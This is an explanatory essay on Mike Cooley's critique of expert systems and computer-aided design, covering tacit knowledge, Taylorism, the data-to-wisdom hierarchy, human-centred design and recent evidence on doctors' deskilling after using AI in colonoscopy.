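# Mike Cooley's critique of expert systems, artificial intelligence and tacit knowledge

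## Who was Mike Cooley, and what were expert systems?

Mike Cooley (1934–2020) was an Irish engineer and trade unionist who spent most of his career in Britain and wrote about how computers affect the people who work with them. His best-known book, *Architect or Bee?*, came out in 1980. Over the next decade he criticised expert systems, programs that give advice in a narrow field by applying stored facts and if-then rules obtained from human experts. He argued that such a program could contain the facts and rules of a field but not the practised judgement of the people who work in it. He also warned that computers would take skill away from designers, doctors and other professionals, much as factory management had taken it from manual workers.

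### Cooley's working life

Cooley grew up in Tuam, County Galway. According to The Irish Times' *Mike Cooley obituary* (2020), he and two friends had to press their school to let them cross the road once a week to learn metalwork and technical drawing. He recalled the scorn of teachers who could not see why a clever boy would want to use his hands. He served an apprenticeship at the local sugar factory, studied mechanical engineering in Bremen, worked in Zurich and moved to London in 1957. In 1962 he joined Lucas Aerospace, a large maker of aircraft systems, as a design engineer. In the 1970s he also chaired the local branch of TASS, the union for technical staff.

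His profession was then moving from the drawing board to computer-aided design (CAD), the use of computers to draw, calculate and modify designs. Cooley studied this change for a doctorate at North East London Polytechnic, completed in March 1981. SETU's *About Professor Michael Cooley*, a page from the Irish university that holds his papers, gives his hypothesis that CAD would cause the same kinds of technical and occupational problems in design work that new machinery had already caused in skilled manual work. The thesis reported that its findings "in total tended to support the hypothesis", and that some problems of Taylorism were beginning to appear in design. This fairly cautious conclusion was milder than what Cooley wrote for wider audiences.

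Taylorism, or scientific management, is the method that the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor developed for machine shops around 1900. Managers study each job, time its motions, settle on one way of doing it and give the worker detailed instructions. This moves planning and judgement from the shop floor to the office. For example, a skilled turner, who shapes metal on a lathe, would otherwise choose the tool, the cutting speed and the order of the cuts. Under Taylor's scheme the office makes those choices and the turner carries them out. Cooley (1987), in *Human Centred Systems*, quoted Taylor's view of the workman: "any improvement he makes upon the instructions given to him is fatal to success".

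Cooley's trade-union work at Lucas made him known well beyond the company. In January 1976 shop stewards from its thirteen sites responded to a wave of redundancies with the Lucas Plan, in which Cooley played a prominent part. The plan ran to about 200 pages and proposed 150 products that the workforce could make instead of armaments. These included dialysis machines and a bus that could also run on rails. Management rejected the plan. *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry* (McLoughlin, 2017) describes how Labour ministers then referred the stewards to a union confederation that would not recognise them.

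Lucas dismissed Cooley in 1981, alleging that he spent too much time on union business and on the concerns of society at large. Right Livelihood, the foundation that gave him its award in 1981, dates the dismissal to 1980 in its biography, *Mike Cooley*. He soon became director of technology at the Greater London Enterprise Board, which London's newly elected left-wing Labour council had set up to create jobs. One worker in eight was unemployed at the time, according to *Technology Networks for Socially Useful Production*. By 1987 the Board's projects included an expert system for family doctors. So Cooley objected to how people were building these programs, and he had some practical stake in building them differently.

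The journal *AI & Society* also took shape at the Board. Gill (2016), in an editorial named after Cooley's book *Architect or Bee?*, recalls a sabbatical there in 1985–86 and a visit to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist and sharp critic of artificial intelligence, and Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, both supported the idea of a European journal. Springer launched it in July 1986, with Cooley as founding chairman of the journal's board; the first volume is dated 1987. (SETU gives 1983, perhaps confusing the launch with a Brighton conference that year attended by several people who later joined the journal's board.) Its original subtitle was "Journal of human-centred systems", Cooley's term for technology designed to build on its users' skill and leave judgement to them.

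### The book and its title

*Architect or Bee?* exists in several versions. The 1980 edition, subtitled *The Human/Technology Relationship*, was almost a home production, edited by Cooley's wife Shirley and published from an address in Slough. South End Press in Boston published an American edition in 1982 under the same subtitle, with an introduction by the historian of technology David Noble. The Hogarth Press published a revised text in 1987, with an introduction by the writer Anthony Barnett and a new subtitle, *The Human Price of Technology*. Gill reads the change of subtitle as reflecting how far technology's effects on society had spread. McLoughlin mentions a retrospective in the book called "The Lucas Combine Ten Years On", which was presumably added in the 1987 revision, since the 1980 edition appeared only four years after the Plan.

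The title comes from a passage in Karl Marx's *Capital*, which Hill, reviewing a later edition, places in chapter 7 of the first volume. Marx grants that a bee's cells would put many an architect to shame, but says that even the worst architect differs from the best bee by building the structure in imagination before building it in reality. He argues that in human labour generally, the result exists in the worker's mind at the start.

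Cooley applied the comparison to work with machines. In his view, a person who decides what to make and then makes it is working like an architect, while a person who only reacts to choices that a system presents is closer to the bee, however good the product. He thought that much of the new design software was pushing people towards working like bees, and he ends the book by telling readers that they will have to choose.

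### How an expert system worked

Work on expert systems began at Stanford University in 1965 with DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. The most famous, MYCIN, came from Stanford's medical school in the mid-1970s and gave advice on serious infections. Rheingold's *Tools for Thought*, a popular 1980s history of computing, describes the common design of expert systems. The program held a store of knowledge about one subject, much of it as if-then rules. A separate part, the inference engine, applied the rules to the case at hand. The user could also ask for the reasons behind a recommendation.

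A small example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a doctor has a feverish patient and needs to know which bacteria the antibiotic must be able to kill. The rule base, meaning the program's set of explicit if-then rules, contains three entries:

1. If the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, then suspect meningitis.
2. If meningitis is suspected and the spinal fluid is cloudy, then suspect bacterial meningitis.
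3. If bacterial meningitis is suspected and the patient is an alcoholic, then choose a treatment that works against diplococcus (bacteria that occur in pairs).

These rules are invented and simplified, but rule 3 is based on a real one that Clancey (1997) quotes in *The Conceptual Nature of Knowledge, Situations, and Activity*. The real rule dates from the years when he helped to build such programs.

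MYCIN reasoned backwards from the question it had to answer, and the same procedure works for these three rules. The inference engine looks for a rule whose "then" part concerns the choice of treatment, and finds rule 3. To use it, the program must establish whether there is reason to suspect bacterial meningitis. Rule 2 can establish that, but it requires a suspicion of meningitis, so the program turns to rule 1. No rule has "stiff neck" as its conclusion, so the program has to ask the doctor. If the doctor confirms the fever and the stiff neck, rule 1 applies. The program then asks about the spinal fluid, and after that about the patient's drinking. If all three rules apply, it recommends cover against diplococcus. If the doctor asks why the patient's drinking matters, the program displays rule 3.

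Using the program is therefore something like a consultation, with questions that depend on earlier answers. But the program can use only the facts its rules mention. If a patient has just returned from a country with an unusual outbreak, that does not affect the program's conclusion until somebody writes a rule about it.

A "knowledge engineer" wrote the rules. DENDRAL's creators had given the program plenty of chemistry but found that they also needed to know how chemists decided which molecular structures were likely, so they interviewed chemists. This grew into a procedure in which knowledge engineers watched experts at work, questioned them, turned what they said into rules, ran the program, showed the experts the results and made revisions until the experts agreed that it worked. Some projects were very ambitious. CADUCEUS, at the University of Pittsburgh, was meant to simulate one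 particular physician's diagnostic skill across the whole range of medicine.

The inference engine contained no medical knowledge, which was commercially important because it could be reused. Researchers took MYCIN's engine without its knowledge of infections, added knowledge of lung disease and got a new program, PUFF. It was natural to conclude that the same could be done for almost any occupation whose experts agreed to be interviewed.

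### What the industry promised

Some evidence supported the enthusiasm. Rheingold describes a Stanford experiment in which MYCIN and eight physicians, five of them faculty specialists in infectious disease, received the histories of the same ten meningitis patients. Eight specialists from outside Stanford then rated all the recommendations, along with the treatment the patients had actually received, without knowing which came from the program. They gave MYCIN the highest rating. This was a real achievement, and the blind comparison was a good way to test it, but the test used ten written case histories of one disease. Somebody else had already examined the patients and decided what to write down, and MYCIN remained an experimental program.

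Claims for expert systems soon went well beyond what such tests had shown. At a business workshop in May 1983, Frederick Hayes-Roth of the new expert-systems company Teknowledge said that on difficult work these programs could "equal or even exceed" the people whose expertise they stored. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, reproduces that statement along with Hayes-Roth's list of situations that called for an expert system. The list included organisations that needed more skilled people than they could recruit or keep, and jobs that demanded more knowledge than anyone could reasonably learn. The sales argument was therefore that expertise was scarce and could be stored.

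Investors and researchers seem to have believed it. More than 7,500 people attended the main international AI conference in Los Angeles in 1985, and Gaines remembers "the atmosphere of a rock concert". When he and a colleague planned a workshop the next year for about forty specialists in obtaining knowledge from experts, over 400 people asked to come. A 1985 market projection had annual revenue from expert systems growing about elevenfold by 1990, and the whole AI market about sixfold.

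Some of the success stories turned out to be exaggerated. Accounts of the period, including Rheingold's, credited the program PROSPECTOR with helping to locate a molybdenum deposit worth tens of millions of dollars. *Fortune* magazine later took back part of its praise. Processed World's *Mind Games* reports that people had made the initial discovery and PROSPECTOR had then found more ore.

The projected market did not arrive. In 2000, Gaines found that Teknowledge was still in business but had only about fifty employees, and that most of the companies behind a list of more than sixty expert-system products had disappeared. Software firms kept using the technique, building if-then rules into ordinary business programs, but stopped calling it artificial intelligence. Some expert systems did what their sellers had said they would. At a plant of the drug company Eli Lilly, one took over the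 routine checking of fermentation tanks from an employee named Phil, saving him forty hours a month. It alerted Phil or an assistant to problems and uncertain cases. Colleagues named it "Phil in a box", and Phil took early retirement in 1993. The record suggests that rule-based programs worked in narrow, stable tasks, and that the forecasters had greatly overestimated how much professional work was like that.

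### Tacit knowledge

To explain such limits, Cooley drew on an idea from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist turned philosopher. Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. Tacit knowledge is what people show in what they can do but cannot fully put into words. Its counterpart, propositional knowledge, consists of facts, formulas and rules that can be stated in sentences.

Polanyi's best-known example, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers to the left, and the resulting curve brings the bicycle upright again. For a given angle of lean, the tightness of the curve must vary inversely with the square of the speed, so a rider going twice as fast needs a curve only a quarter as tight. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule. People learn to ride by practising, and the rule would not help a beginner much, because nobody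 can work out the curve while falling and the formula leaves out most of what a rider responds to.

The example leaves the question of expert systems open, though. Although the cyclist cannot state the rule, a physicist can, and a machine could presumably apply it fast enough to stay upright. A patient enough knowledge engineer might likewise write down the rules that doctors follow but cannot state. Many people in the field took something like this for granted. Clancey, who worked in it from 1974 to 1987, recalls that he and his colleagues knew a physician's knowledge went beyond what their programs contained, but assumed that the rest "simply consisted of more rules".

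## Why did Cooley think rules could not hold what an expert knows?

Cooley did not accept that the rest of a physician's knowledge consisted of more rules. He sketched his alternative near the end of the 1987 article, in a few sentences and two small figures. One figure has an inner region for the facts of a field, which can supply a "rule-based core". Around this core he put tacit knowledge, heuristics (rules of thumb), fuzzy reasoning (reasoning with vague terms such as "rather stiff"), intuition and imagination.

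### One patient in Cooley's figure

Cooley did not work through a case, but the feverish patient from the MYCIN example can serve as one. The core contains the three rules about meningitis and the textbook facts behind them, all of which a program can store.

Somebody still has to decide whether the neck is stiff. A patient with flu may also wince when bending forward, and a doctor tells the two apart partly by feeling how much the neck resists. This is tacit knowledge, but the program receives only the result, as a yes or a no. If the neck is slightly stiff and the fever is falling, the doctor has to reason with vague quantities. One heuristic might be to take it seriously when a parent insists that the child has never been like this before. The doctor may also have an intuition that the patient is sicker than the measurements suggest, and start treatment early. The doctor uses imagination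 to think of an explanation that nobody has raised, such as an infection caught abroad.

The border between core and surround is less sharp than it looks in the figure. Edward Feigenbaum, who helped to create DENDRAL, also divided an expert's knowledge into "the facts of the domain" and heuristics, or rules of thumb, as Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus report in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*. But Feigenbaum put both into the program, and experts were interviewed largely to collect their rules of thumb. Some vague reasoning was also possible, since engineers had been developing a logic of degrees since the 1960s and MYCIN could estimate how reliable its conclusions were. So the real dispute was about tacit knowledge, intuition and imagination.

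### "Cannot or should not"

Cooley wrote that the outer part "cannot or should not be reduced to a rule base". He was claiming both that no set of rules, however long, would do the work of an expert's judgement and that, even if somebody could write such rules, people would lose something by relying on them. A program that matched the best doctors would be strong evidence against the first claim but would barely affect the second.

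The 1987 article offers fairly little support for the claim that rules cannot hold what an expert knows. Cooley describes how designers assemble quantitative information and then make a qualitative judgement, and he says nobody can readily state when that judgement is needed. But he calls this process "as yet" ill-defined and ill-researched, so more research might still define it.

Cooley has a stronger argument in a passage he quotes from R. S. Silver, writing in *New Scientist* in 1975. Scientists gain clarity by abstracting common features from particular cases. Silver argued that when the factors are very numerous and complex, the abstraction itself does damage and leads to wrong results. Adding rules might not help, because every rule includes a few conditions and leaves out everything else about the patient, and the omitted details may matter in combination. The argument depends on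 the degree of complexity, though, and Silver doesn't specify in the passage how much is too much. MYCIN's results on ten meningitis cases suggest that meningitis may not have been complex enough for this problem to arise.

Twenty years later, in *From Judgment to Calculation* (2007), Cooley added an argument from his trade-union experience. He observed that the way to stop anything is to work to rule, which means doing exactly what the rulebook requires and nothing more. Ordinary work must therefore depend on many things that the rulebook omits. However, I see nothing in this argument to prevent a knowledge engineer who watched the same staff for long enough from writing a better rulebook.

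The 1987 article uses Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" without citing him, and its reference list omits Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of artificial intelligence. Cooley quotes both men in 2007, and a chapter published the next year lists them in its references. He seems to have reached his view through engineering and the shop floor and added the philosophers later as support, though he may well have read them earlier.

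Polanyi explained why experts might be unable to report what they know, which the 1987 article did not. In the paper that Cooley quotes, Polanyi distinguished attending to a thing from relying on it in order to attend to something else. A doctor attending to how ill a patient is relies on skin colour, breathing and posture without attending to any of them. When a knowledge engineer asks for the clues, the doctor has to start attending to them one by one, and may sincerely give a list that is incomplete or wrong.

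### Dreyfus on how people become experts

The Dreyfus brothers, a philosopher and an applied mathematician at Berkeley, gave a fuller argument for "cannot". They published it in *Mind over Machine* in 1986 and restated it in the later essay. Most people assume that learners start with particular cases and gradually extract rules from them. The brothers thought that adults who learn by instruction go the other way, and described five stages, here with their example of a driver:

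1. A novice applies rules to features that anybody can recognise, such as changing to second gear at ten miles an hour.
2. An advanced beginner also uses signs learned from examples, such as the sound of a straining engine, which words describe poorly.
3. A competent driver faces too many relevant details, so chooses a plan and ignores whatever does not bear on it. On a bend, this driver considers the speed and the road surface before deciding that the car is going too fast.
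4. A proficient driver feels at once that the car is going too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake.
5. An expert slows down by the right amount without deliberating.

In their account, good and bad outcomes gradually train the brain to sort situations into finer and finer classes, each with its own response. By one estimate, a chess master can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position. Stuart Dreyfus once had the international master Julio Kaplan play a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers spoken at about one per second. Kaplan more than held his own over a series of games. This suggests that strong players can play well without much conscious calculation, although it was an informal test of one player.

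It also does not settle whether Kaplan was following rules unconsciously. Feigenbaum thought that experts do. He argued that people learning to tie their shoes have to think about each step, but later the knowledge is "compiled" and no longer needs attention. Yet when he proposed a rule in his interviews, experts would agree and then add that anyone who had seen enough patients would know it was not really true. Feigenbaum complained that knowledge could turn into "ten thousand special cases". Dreyfus and Dreyfus replied that expertise consists of such special cases. They argued that an expert pressed for rules goes back to the ones taught to beginners, so a program built from them will be "at best competent".

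This was too strong as a forecast of what machines could do. Specialists had already rated MYCIN's advice above that of faculty experts, if only on a narrow test. In 1997, about when the brothers wrote the essay, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions, which is not how Kaplan played. So a person can accept the Dreyfus account of human skill and still deny that it limits what a machine can achieve by other means, including learning from examples.

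The brothers also disagree with Cooley's figure, although he later quoted them with approval. They think an expert normally no longer relies on rules, whereas Cooley puts rules at the centre of expertise and judgement around them. If they are right, the figure describes an expert's mind poorly, but it could still be a sensible plan for dividing work between an expert and a program, with the program supplying a competent core. Cooley remarked in 2007 that decisions are probably best when judgement and calculation interact, which fits this second reading.

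### Clancey's change of mind

Clancey came to a similar view, having once assumed that more rules would be enough. While building expert systems, he and his colleagues had realised that perception and movement were hard to describe in rules, but they treated these as peripheral to intelligence.

By 1997 Clancey thought this had been a mistake about what knowledge is. Rules, textbooks and blueprints are descriptions that knowledgeable people write and interpret. The knowledge itself, he argued, is a capacity to coordinate what one perceives, says and does, and nobody can inventory it the way they can a rule base. He took an example from the anthropologist Jean Lave, who studied grocery shoppers. Shoppers may look incompetent on a mathematics test yet be perfectly able to compare packages and choose the one that suits them. An observer who judges such choices by school algebra will miss this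 ability.

The rules also left out the social side of professional work. Clancey argued that people act with a sense of their role, what their colleagues value and what a policy is for. In the meningitis example, the rule about alcoholic patients identifies a likely organism, but it doesn't cover whether a particular patient will finish a course of tablets at home, or who should discuss this with them.

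Clancey's testimony carries some weight because he had spent his early career working from the opposite assumption. But he offered his conclusion only as a hypothesis about machines built from "networks of words alone", and he thought artificial intelligence needed a better idea of knowledge to reproduce what the brain does.

### Why engineers discounted judgement

Cooley had an explanation for why capable engineers overlooked all this. By convention, he wrote in 1987, people call a system scientific only if it is predictable, repeatable and mathematically quantifiable. Judgement is often none of these. Two good doctors may disagree about the same patient, one of them may decide differently next week, and neither can quantify a hunch. Engineers who also believe that good design reduces uncertainty will then see people as a source of it and try to design them out. Cooley thought this was backwards,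 because people's ability to handle the unexpected makes a system more robust.

This is a believable description of some engineers' ideals but too narrow as an account of science, since geologists study eruptions that they cannot repeat. Polanyi also thought that scientists use judgement. *Tacit knowledge* (2009), a blog post about his work, presents his 1958 book as a critique of the idea that scientific knowledge is a system of logical statements. For Polanyi, the fault lies with a bad theory of science. Cooley's wording moved away from this view, from saying in 1987 that the three criteria "tend to preclude" judgement to saying by 2007 that they do so "by definition".

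His later examples concern the authority of numbers. In a British trial, the paediatrician Roy Meadow put the odds against two natural cot deaths in one family at 73 million to one. The figure impressed the court, but Cooley reports that the odds later turned out to be closer to two hundred to one. Meadow had treated the two deaths as independent, which was a bad judgement about families, and statisticians exposed the error with better calculations. The case supports Cooley's view that calculation needs judgement, but it gives no reason to prefer judgement alone.

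Another of his cases is weaker. Paediatricians gave a baby a fatal dose of morphine, 15 milligrams instead of 0.15, although a nurse had warned them that it was obviously wrong. The nurse was right, but a simple rule about maximum doses would also have caught the mistake.

Cooley wrote in 2007 that it was no longer enough to ask "Can we do it?" and that people also had to ask "Should we do it?" His main reason for answering "should not" is that people who rely on a system may lose the ability to question or modify what it produces. The Dreyfus brothers had a related worry about courts. A ballistics witness who has examined thousands of bullets may simply see that a bullet came from a particular gun, yet the jury will want marks and principles, and may prefer a less expert witness who argues well. But juries have good reason to want explanations, because confident experts are sometimes wrong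 and a defendant can do very little to challenge a hunch. Explicit rules have the advantage that other people can inspect them.

### The medical system planned in London

Cooley wanted that advantage too, as his plans at the Greater London Enterprise Board show. The medical expert system there was meant to spread specialist knowledge from a small elite of consultants to family doctors and the community. Its designers intended the database to let a family doctor see the assumptions behind it, and they did not try to reduce the doctor's knowledge to rules. The program would hold the rule-based core, and the people in the surgery would contribute the rest.

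The London system would differ from MYCIN mainly by showing the doctor and the patient a range of treatments instead of recommending one. Cooley hoped that this would oblige them to talk to each other, and would avoid what he considered a major defect of Western scientific method, "the notion of the one best way". One patient with moderately raised blood pressure may want tablets while another may prefer to try losing weight first, and no fact about blood pressure settles which of them is right. With meningitis, there may be little to discuss and no time to do so.

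So Cooley objected to expert systems meant to replace the expert's judgement, but was willing to build ones that gave people more to judge with. He also hoped to bring such systems into factories, because he considered a skilled machinist as much an expert as a doctor or lawyer. The London design would still have left considerable power with whoever chose which treatments appeared on the screen. Making the assumptions visible reduces that problem but does not remove it. The work was at an early stage in 1987, and Cooley reported no trial with patients, so it shows what he wanted but not whether the design worked.

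### From data to wisdom

The article's other figure shows a loop running from data through information, knowledge and wisdom to action, with noise at the data end and signal at the other. Cooley wanted designers to concentrate on knowledge and wisdom. In 2007 he explained that a person's understanding of the situation turns data into information, applying the information turns it into knowledge, and a culture that absorbs the knowledge turns it into wisdom. A column of temperature readings, for instance, is data. The fact that the patient's fever has been rising for three days is information, and knowing how to treat it is knowledge. Wisdom might be the medical profession's accumulated sense of when to leave a fever alone.

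The safest date for Cooley's version of this data-information-knowledge-wisdom hierarchy is 1987, when both the article and the revised edition of *Architect or Bee?* appeared. Writers on the hierarchy often say that Cooley used it in the book's 1980 edition, but the essay they cite for this, Sharma's *The origin of DIKW Hierarchy* (2008), refers to the 1987 Hogarth edition, where the hierarchy comes up in a discussion of tacit knowledge and common sense. That edition was substantially revised and has 193 pages, compared with 104 in 1980.

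Others had used similar schemes much earlier. T. S. Eliot asked in *The Rock* (1934) where the wisdom lost in knowledge was, and the knowledge lost in information. The economist Kenneth Boulding ranked signals, messages, information and knowledge in 1955, and Nicholas Henry, an American scholar of public administration, distinguished data, information and knowledge in 1974. In 1982 Harlan Cleveland described a hierarchy of information, knowledge and wisdom in *The Futurist* and named it after Eliot.

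Two management scholars did most to spread the four-part version. In 1987, Milan Zeleny matched the levels to "know-nothing", "know-what", "know-how" and "know-why". Russell Ackoff included an extra level, called understanding, in the version he presented in a 1988 address and printed in 1989. Bernstein's *The Data-Information-Knowledge-Wisdom Hierarchy and its Antithesis* credits Ackoff with first combining all the terms in a single formula, but Zeleny and Cooley had both done so by 1987.

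Ackoff and Cooley used the scheme for rather different purposes. For Ackoff, knowledge lets people turn information into instructions and so control a system. That is close to the work of Taylor's planning office, which Cooley spent much of his life opposing. Ackoff also estimated, apparently without any measurements, that the average mind is forty per cent data, thirty per cent information, twenty per cent knowledge, ten per cent understanding and virtually no wisdom.

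Scholars have since criticized the hierarchy. They do not agree on what the levels mean, and a survey published in 2007 collected 130 definitions of data, information and knowledge from 45 researchers. Bernstein doubts that the levels match the stages by which knowledge develops, and cites Martin Frické, who wanted information science to abandon the hierarchy. Critics also point out that knowledge often comes first and determines which data people collect. For example, a doctor sends spinal fluid to the laboratory because she already suspects meningitis.

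Cooley can partly answer this last objection. He held that data become information only through a person's understanding of the situation, so judgement enters at the first step, and in a loop an action can lead to new data. But this answer makes his advice to designers harder to follow, because if working with data already takes judgement, it is unclear what concentrating on the wisdom end would involve. Communication engineers use "noise" for disturbances that corrupt a message, and a laboratory result that a diagnosis may depend on is not noise in that sense. The lack of agreed definitions is a problem for Cooley as well, because he gives no test for telling knowledge from wisdom. His case against purely rule-based expert systems rests on the claim that an expert's judgement goes beyond any rules the expert can supply, so it would be just as strong without the hierarchy or the loop.

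## Why did Cooley expect computers to deskill professionals, and has it happened?

An employer can use a program to change an expert's job even if the program is not as good as the expert. Cooley expected firms to reorganize professional work around whatever the computer could do and leave people the rest. This would cause deskilling, which is the loss of skill, or of the need for skill, when employers divide work up or hand it to machines. The two losses can happen separately. An architect whose job has been reduced to choosing options from a menu may still be able to design a house, at least for a while.

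### From the workshop to the design office

Taylorism was good for designers at first. When managers took planning away from machinists, it moved to the office, and Cooley noted in 1987 that this gave office staff more thinking to do. For about seventy years scientific management broke up one manual trade after another, even toolmaking, while people in laboratories and design offices still did their jobs from start to finish.

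He thought it naive to expect this to last. As industry came to depend on science, scientists and designers became an ordinary part of the workforce, and computers then gave employers a reason to treat them that way. A firm that has bought very expensive equipment wants it in use all day, so the machine starts to set the pace of work. The firm also has reason to split design into routine tasks, time them and fit them to the machine, much as Taylor had done with metalworking.

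Cooley found a precedent in Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century pioneer of computing, who wrote that the division of labour applied "with equal success to mental as well as mechanical operations". Babbage's model was a French project of the 1790s to calculate mathematical tables. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, and dozens of clerks did little but add and subtract.

This account gives employers a believable motive, but part of it depends on computers being expensive compared with designers' wages, as the systems Cooley knew in the 1970s were. A firm that gives every designer a cheap personal computer loses little when a computer sits idle, although it may still want to save on wages.

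### Why Cooley would not split design in two

Advocates of CAD could reply that the computer would take only the dull part of the job. Machines are faster and more consistent than people but lack their creativity, so each could do what it was good at. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had proposed such a partnership in 1960. Cooley thought that dividing the work this way brought Taylor's separation of hand and brain into design.

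Cooley argued that nobody can split design into a creative part and a routine part and later recombine them. Suppose an engineer calculates the stresses in a bracket and finds that it must be thicker. The engineer may thicken it, or may notice that moving two bolt holes would remove the problem, which requires a different calculation. Deciding what to calculate next takes judgment, even though the arithmetic is routine. He also argued that the order of the steps matters and that the balance between them varies from product to product.

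This is a good objection to a manager who divides the work in two beforehand and gives the parts to different people, but it is weaker against a designer who hands a calculation to the computer when it suits and takes the result back. Cooley did not object to the designer's way of working, as the machines he recommended show.

### Architects with a box of parts

Cooley said architects had believed they were safe from deskilling because they thought of their work as an art. His counterexample was HARNESS, a software package that treated a building as a communication route, something like a central corridor. The computer stored a set of predetermined building elements. Architects could arrange these along the route on a screen, but could not change them or invent new ones. Cooley compared the package to a sophisticated Lego set and said it reduced architects to the behaviour of bees.

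Cooley's evidence of lasting harm was second-hand. At a British Computer Society meeting, architects working for a local authority said that colleagues who had used CAD systems for two or three years found it extremely hard to get normal design work because employers regarded them as deskilled. This harmed their careers, but the employers may have been guessing, and nobody seems to have tested what the architects could still do. Cooley called for research into whether the problem was CAD itself or only how firms used it.

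His figures on strain are even weaker. He reported that his own union, the AUEW, had found that computers forced up the rate of decisions in some mechanical design work "by approximately 1900". This presumably means per cent, or twenty decisions where there had been one, but Cooley gave no unit or reference. He also wrote that an engineer's design efficiency at a screen falls by 30–40 per cent in the first hour and 70–80 per cent in the second. He cited A. Bernholz in the proceedings of a 1973 CAD conference in Eindhoven, but didn't say how many engineers took part, what they were designing or how anyone measured efficiency. If the figures had applied to ordinary design work, employers would have got very little from the continuous use that Cooley said they wanted.

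Others shared the general worry. In 1974 a working party of the International Federation for Information Processing suggested that mental hazards caused by inhumanely designed computer systems should be a punishable offence. But the numbers are weak evidence, and they describe the screens of the early 1970s.

### Machines designed the other way

Cooley began with the lathe to show that engineers could have chosen differently. By the 1970s many workshops had numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following instructions on a tape. Somebody wrote these instructions in a symbolic language, defining and naming points, lines and surfaces, then ordering the tool to move along them. The skilled turner's knowledge of how to make the cut went into the program, and the turner was left to mind the machine.

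In a 1975 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, David Gossard worked on an alternative called analogic part programming. The machinist sees the metal, the clamps and the cutting tool on a display, and moves the tool by turning a crank or pushing a joystick. The system records these movements and converts them into the program. A machinist who knows how to make the cut can program it by making it on the screen, without learning the symbolic language.

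Large companies and funding bodies showed no enthusiasm. Cooley called their response an entirely political judgement, but he gave no comparison of cost, speed or accuracy that would rule out a technical reason. For instance, a company making parts with complicated curves might prefer a mathematical description to the manual skill of even a very good machinist.

For professional work, Cooley turned to Howard Rosenbrock, a British control engineer. Control engineers design devices such as the governor that holds an engine at a steady speed. A governor that reacts too strongly makes the engine's speed swing up and down, and one that reacts too weakly takes too long to correct it. Rosenbrock thought CAD could develop in two ways. Engineers could "subdivide and codify the design process" until a less experienced person could do it through a series of simple choices, or give experienced designers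 better tools. Rosenbrock's own system did the heavy calculation and drew displays from which a designer could judge stability, speed of response and sensitivity to disturbances. If the design was unsatisfactory, the shape of the display suggested how to improve it, but the designer decided what to change.

The largest attempt was a European project to build a human-centred factory system, with nine partners in three countries and £3.8 million from the European Community over three years. Danish teams worked on design, German teams on production planning and British teams on manufacturing, and the Greater London Enterprise Board coordinated the project. The partners built a working prototype. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's record of the research it funds, the prototype ran on networked personal computers and used existing software wherever possible. One module let people draw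 a sketch by hand, discuss it and send the finished version to a CAD system.

The partners demonstrated the manufacturing side at a Rolls-Royce plant in Leavesden, where operators ran a group of lathes, and at a factory near Portsmouth that made electrical connectors. They showed the planning software at the University of Bremen. CORDIS says these demonstrations proved the approach flexible and robust, but gives no figures comparing them with conventional automation.

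The project showed that engineers could build a human-centred system, but it is doubtful that other firms adopted it. Six of the organisations involved, including Rolls-Royce, expected to market products and services based on the system during 1990, but CORDIS records no later sales or installations. According to CORDIS, a company installing such a system for the first time would need significant changes in its organisation, culture, training and finance, which may have put buyers off. Badham (1992), in *Theoretical Reflections from Experiences with Computer Aided Design and Manufacturing*, called the human-centred approach "still highly controversial" and added that its supporters disagreed about what the term meant.

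### When professionals cannot question the answer

By 2007 Cooley was less concerned with the pace of work than with what people could still check. In *From judgment to calculation* he warned of "an abject dependency on the machine" that left people unable to disagree with a result or even question it. He thought professionals who accepted this might be giving up their professional responsibility. He also repeated a saying that the people who use computers best know roughly what the answer is before the calculation.

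The nurse who objected to the morphine dose had a rough idea of what a normal dose looks like. Someone who has never learned this can rely only on the printed figure.

*Algorithms Don't Have A Future*, a 2024 philosophy paper, asks how calculation can be replacing judgement, as critics such as Cooley complain, if the two are different in nature, as they also hold. Cooley could give a fairly simple answer. A bank can replace a manager who knows the borrowers with a credit score, even if the score does not do what the manager did. Customers find out later whether anything was lost.

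### Doctors after three months with AI

Researchers have since tested parts of the warning. In Poland, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who had become used to AI worked without it. In late 2021, four centres introduced a system that marks suspected growths on the screen during a bowel examination. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

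The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 patients to 22.4 per cent of 648. The drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

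However, the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. The fall was also largest at the centres that had started with high detection rates, where some decline would be likely by chance.

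Another of the study's results is hard to explain by deskilling alone. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, no better than before it was introduced. Earlier trials had found that such systems raise detection by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials exaggerated the benefit because exposure to AI had made the doctors worse at working without it. But a change in the patients or the workload could also have lowered detection both with and without AI.

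If the AI was responsible, it probably affected attention more than skill, since people seem unlikely to forget 28 years of practice in three months. Romańczyk told *Fortune* that the result was a surprise and attributed it partly to over-reliance (Rogelberg 2025). By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary in the journal *Endoscopy*, describes Okumura and colleagues' findings on AI-assisted colonoscopy as a reassuring signal.

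### Learning with the answer available

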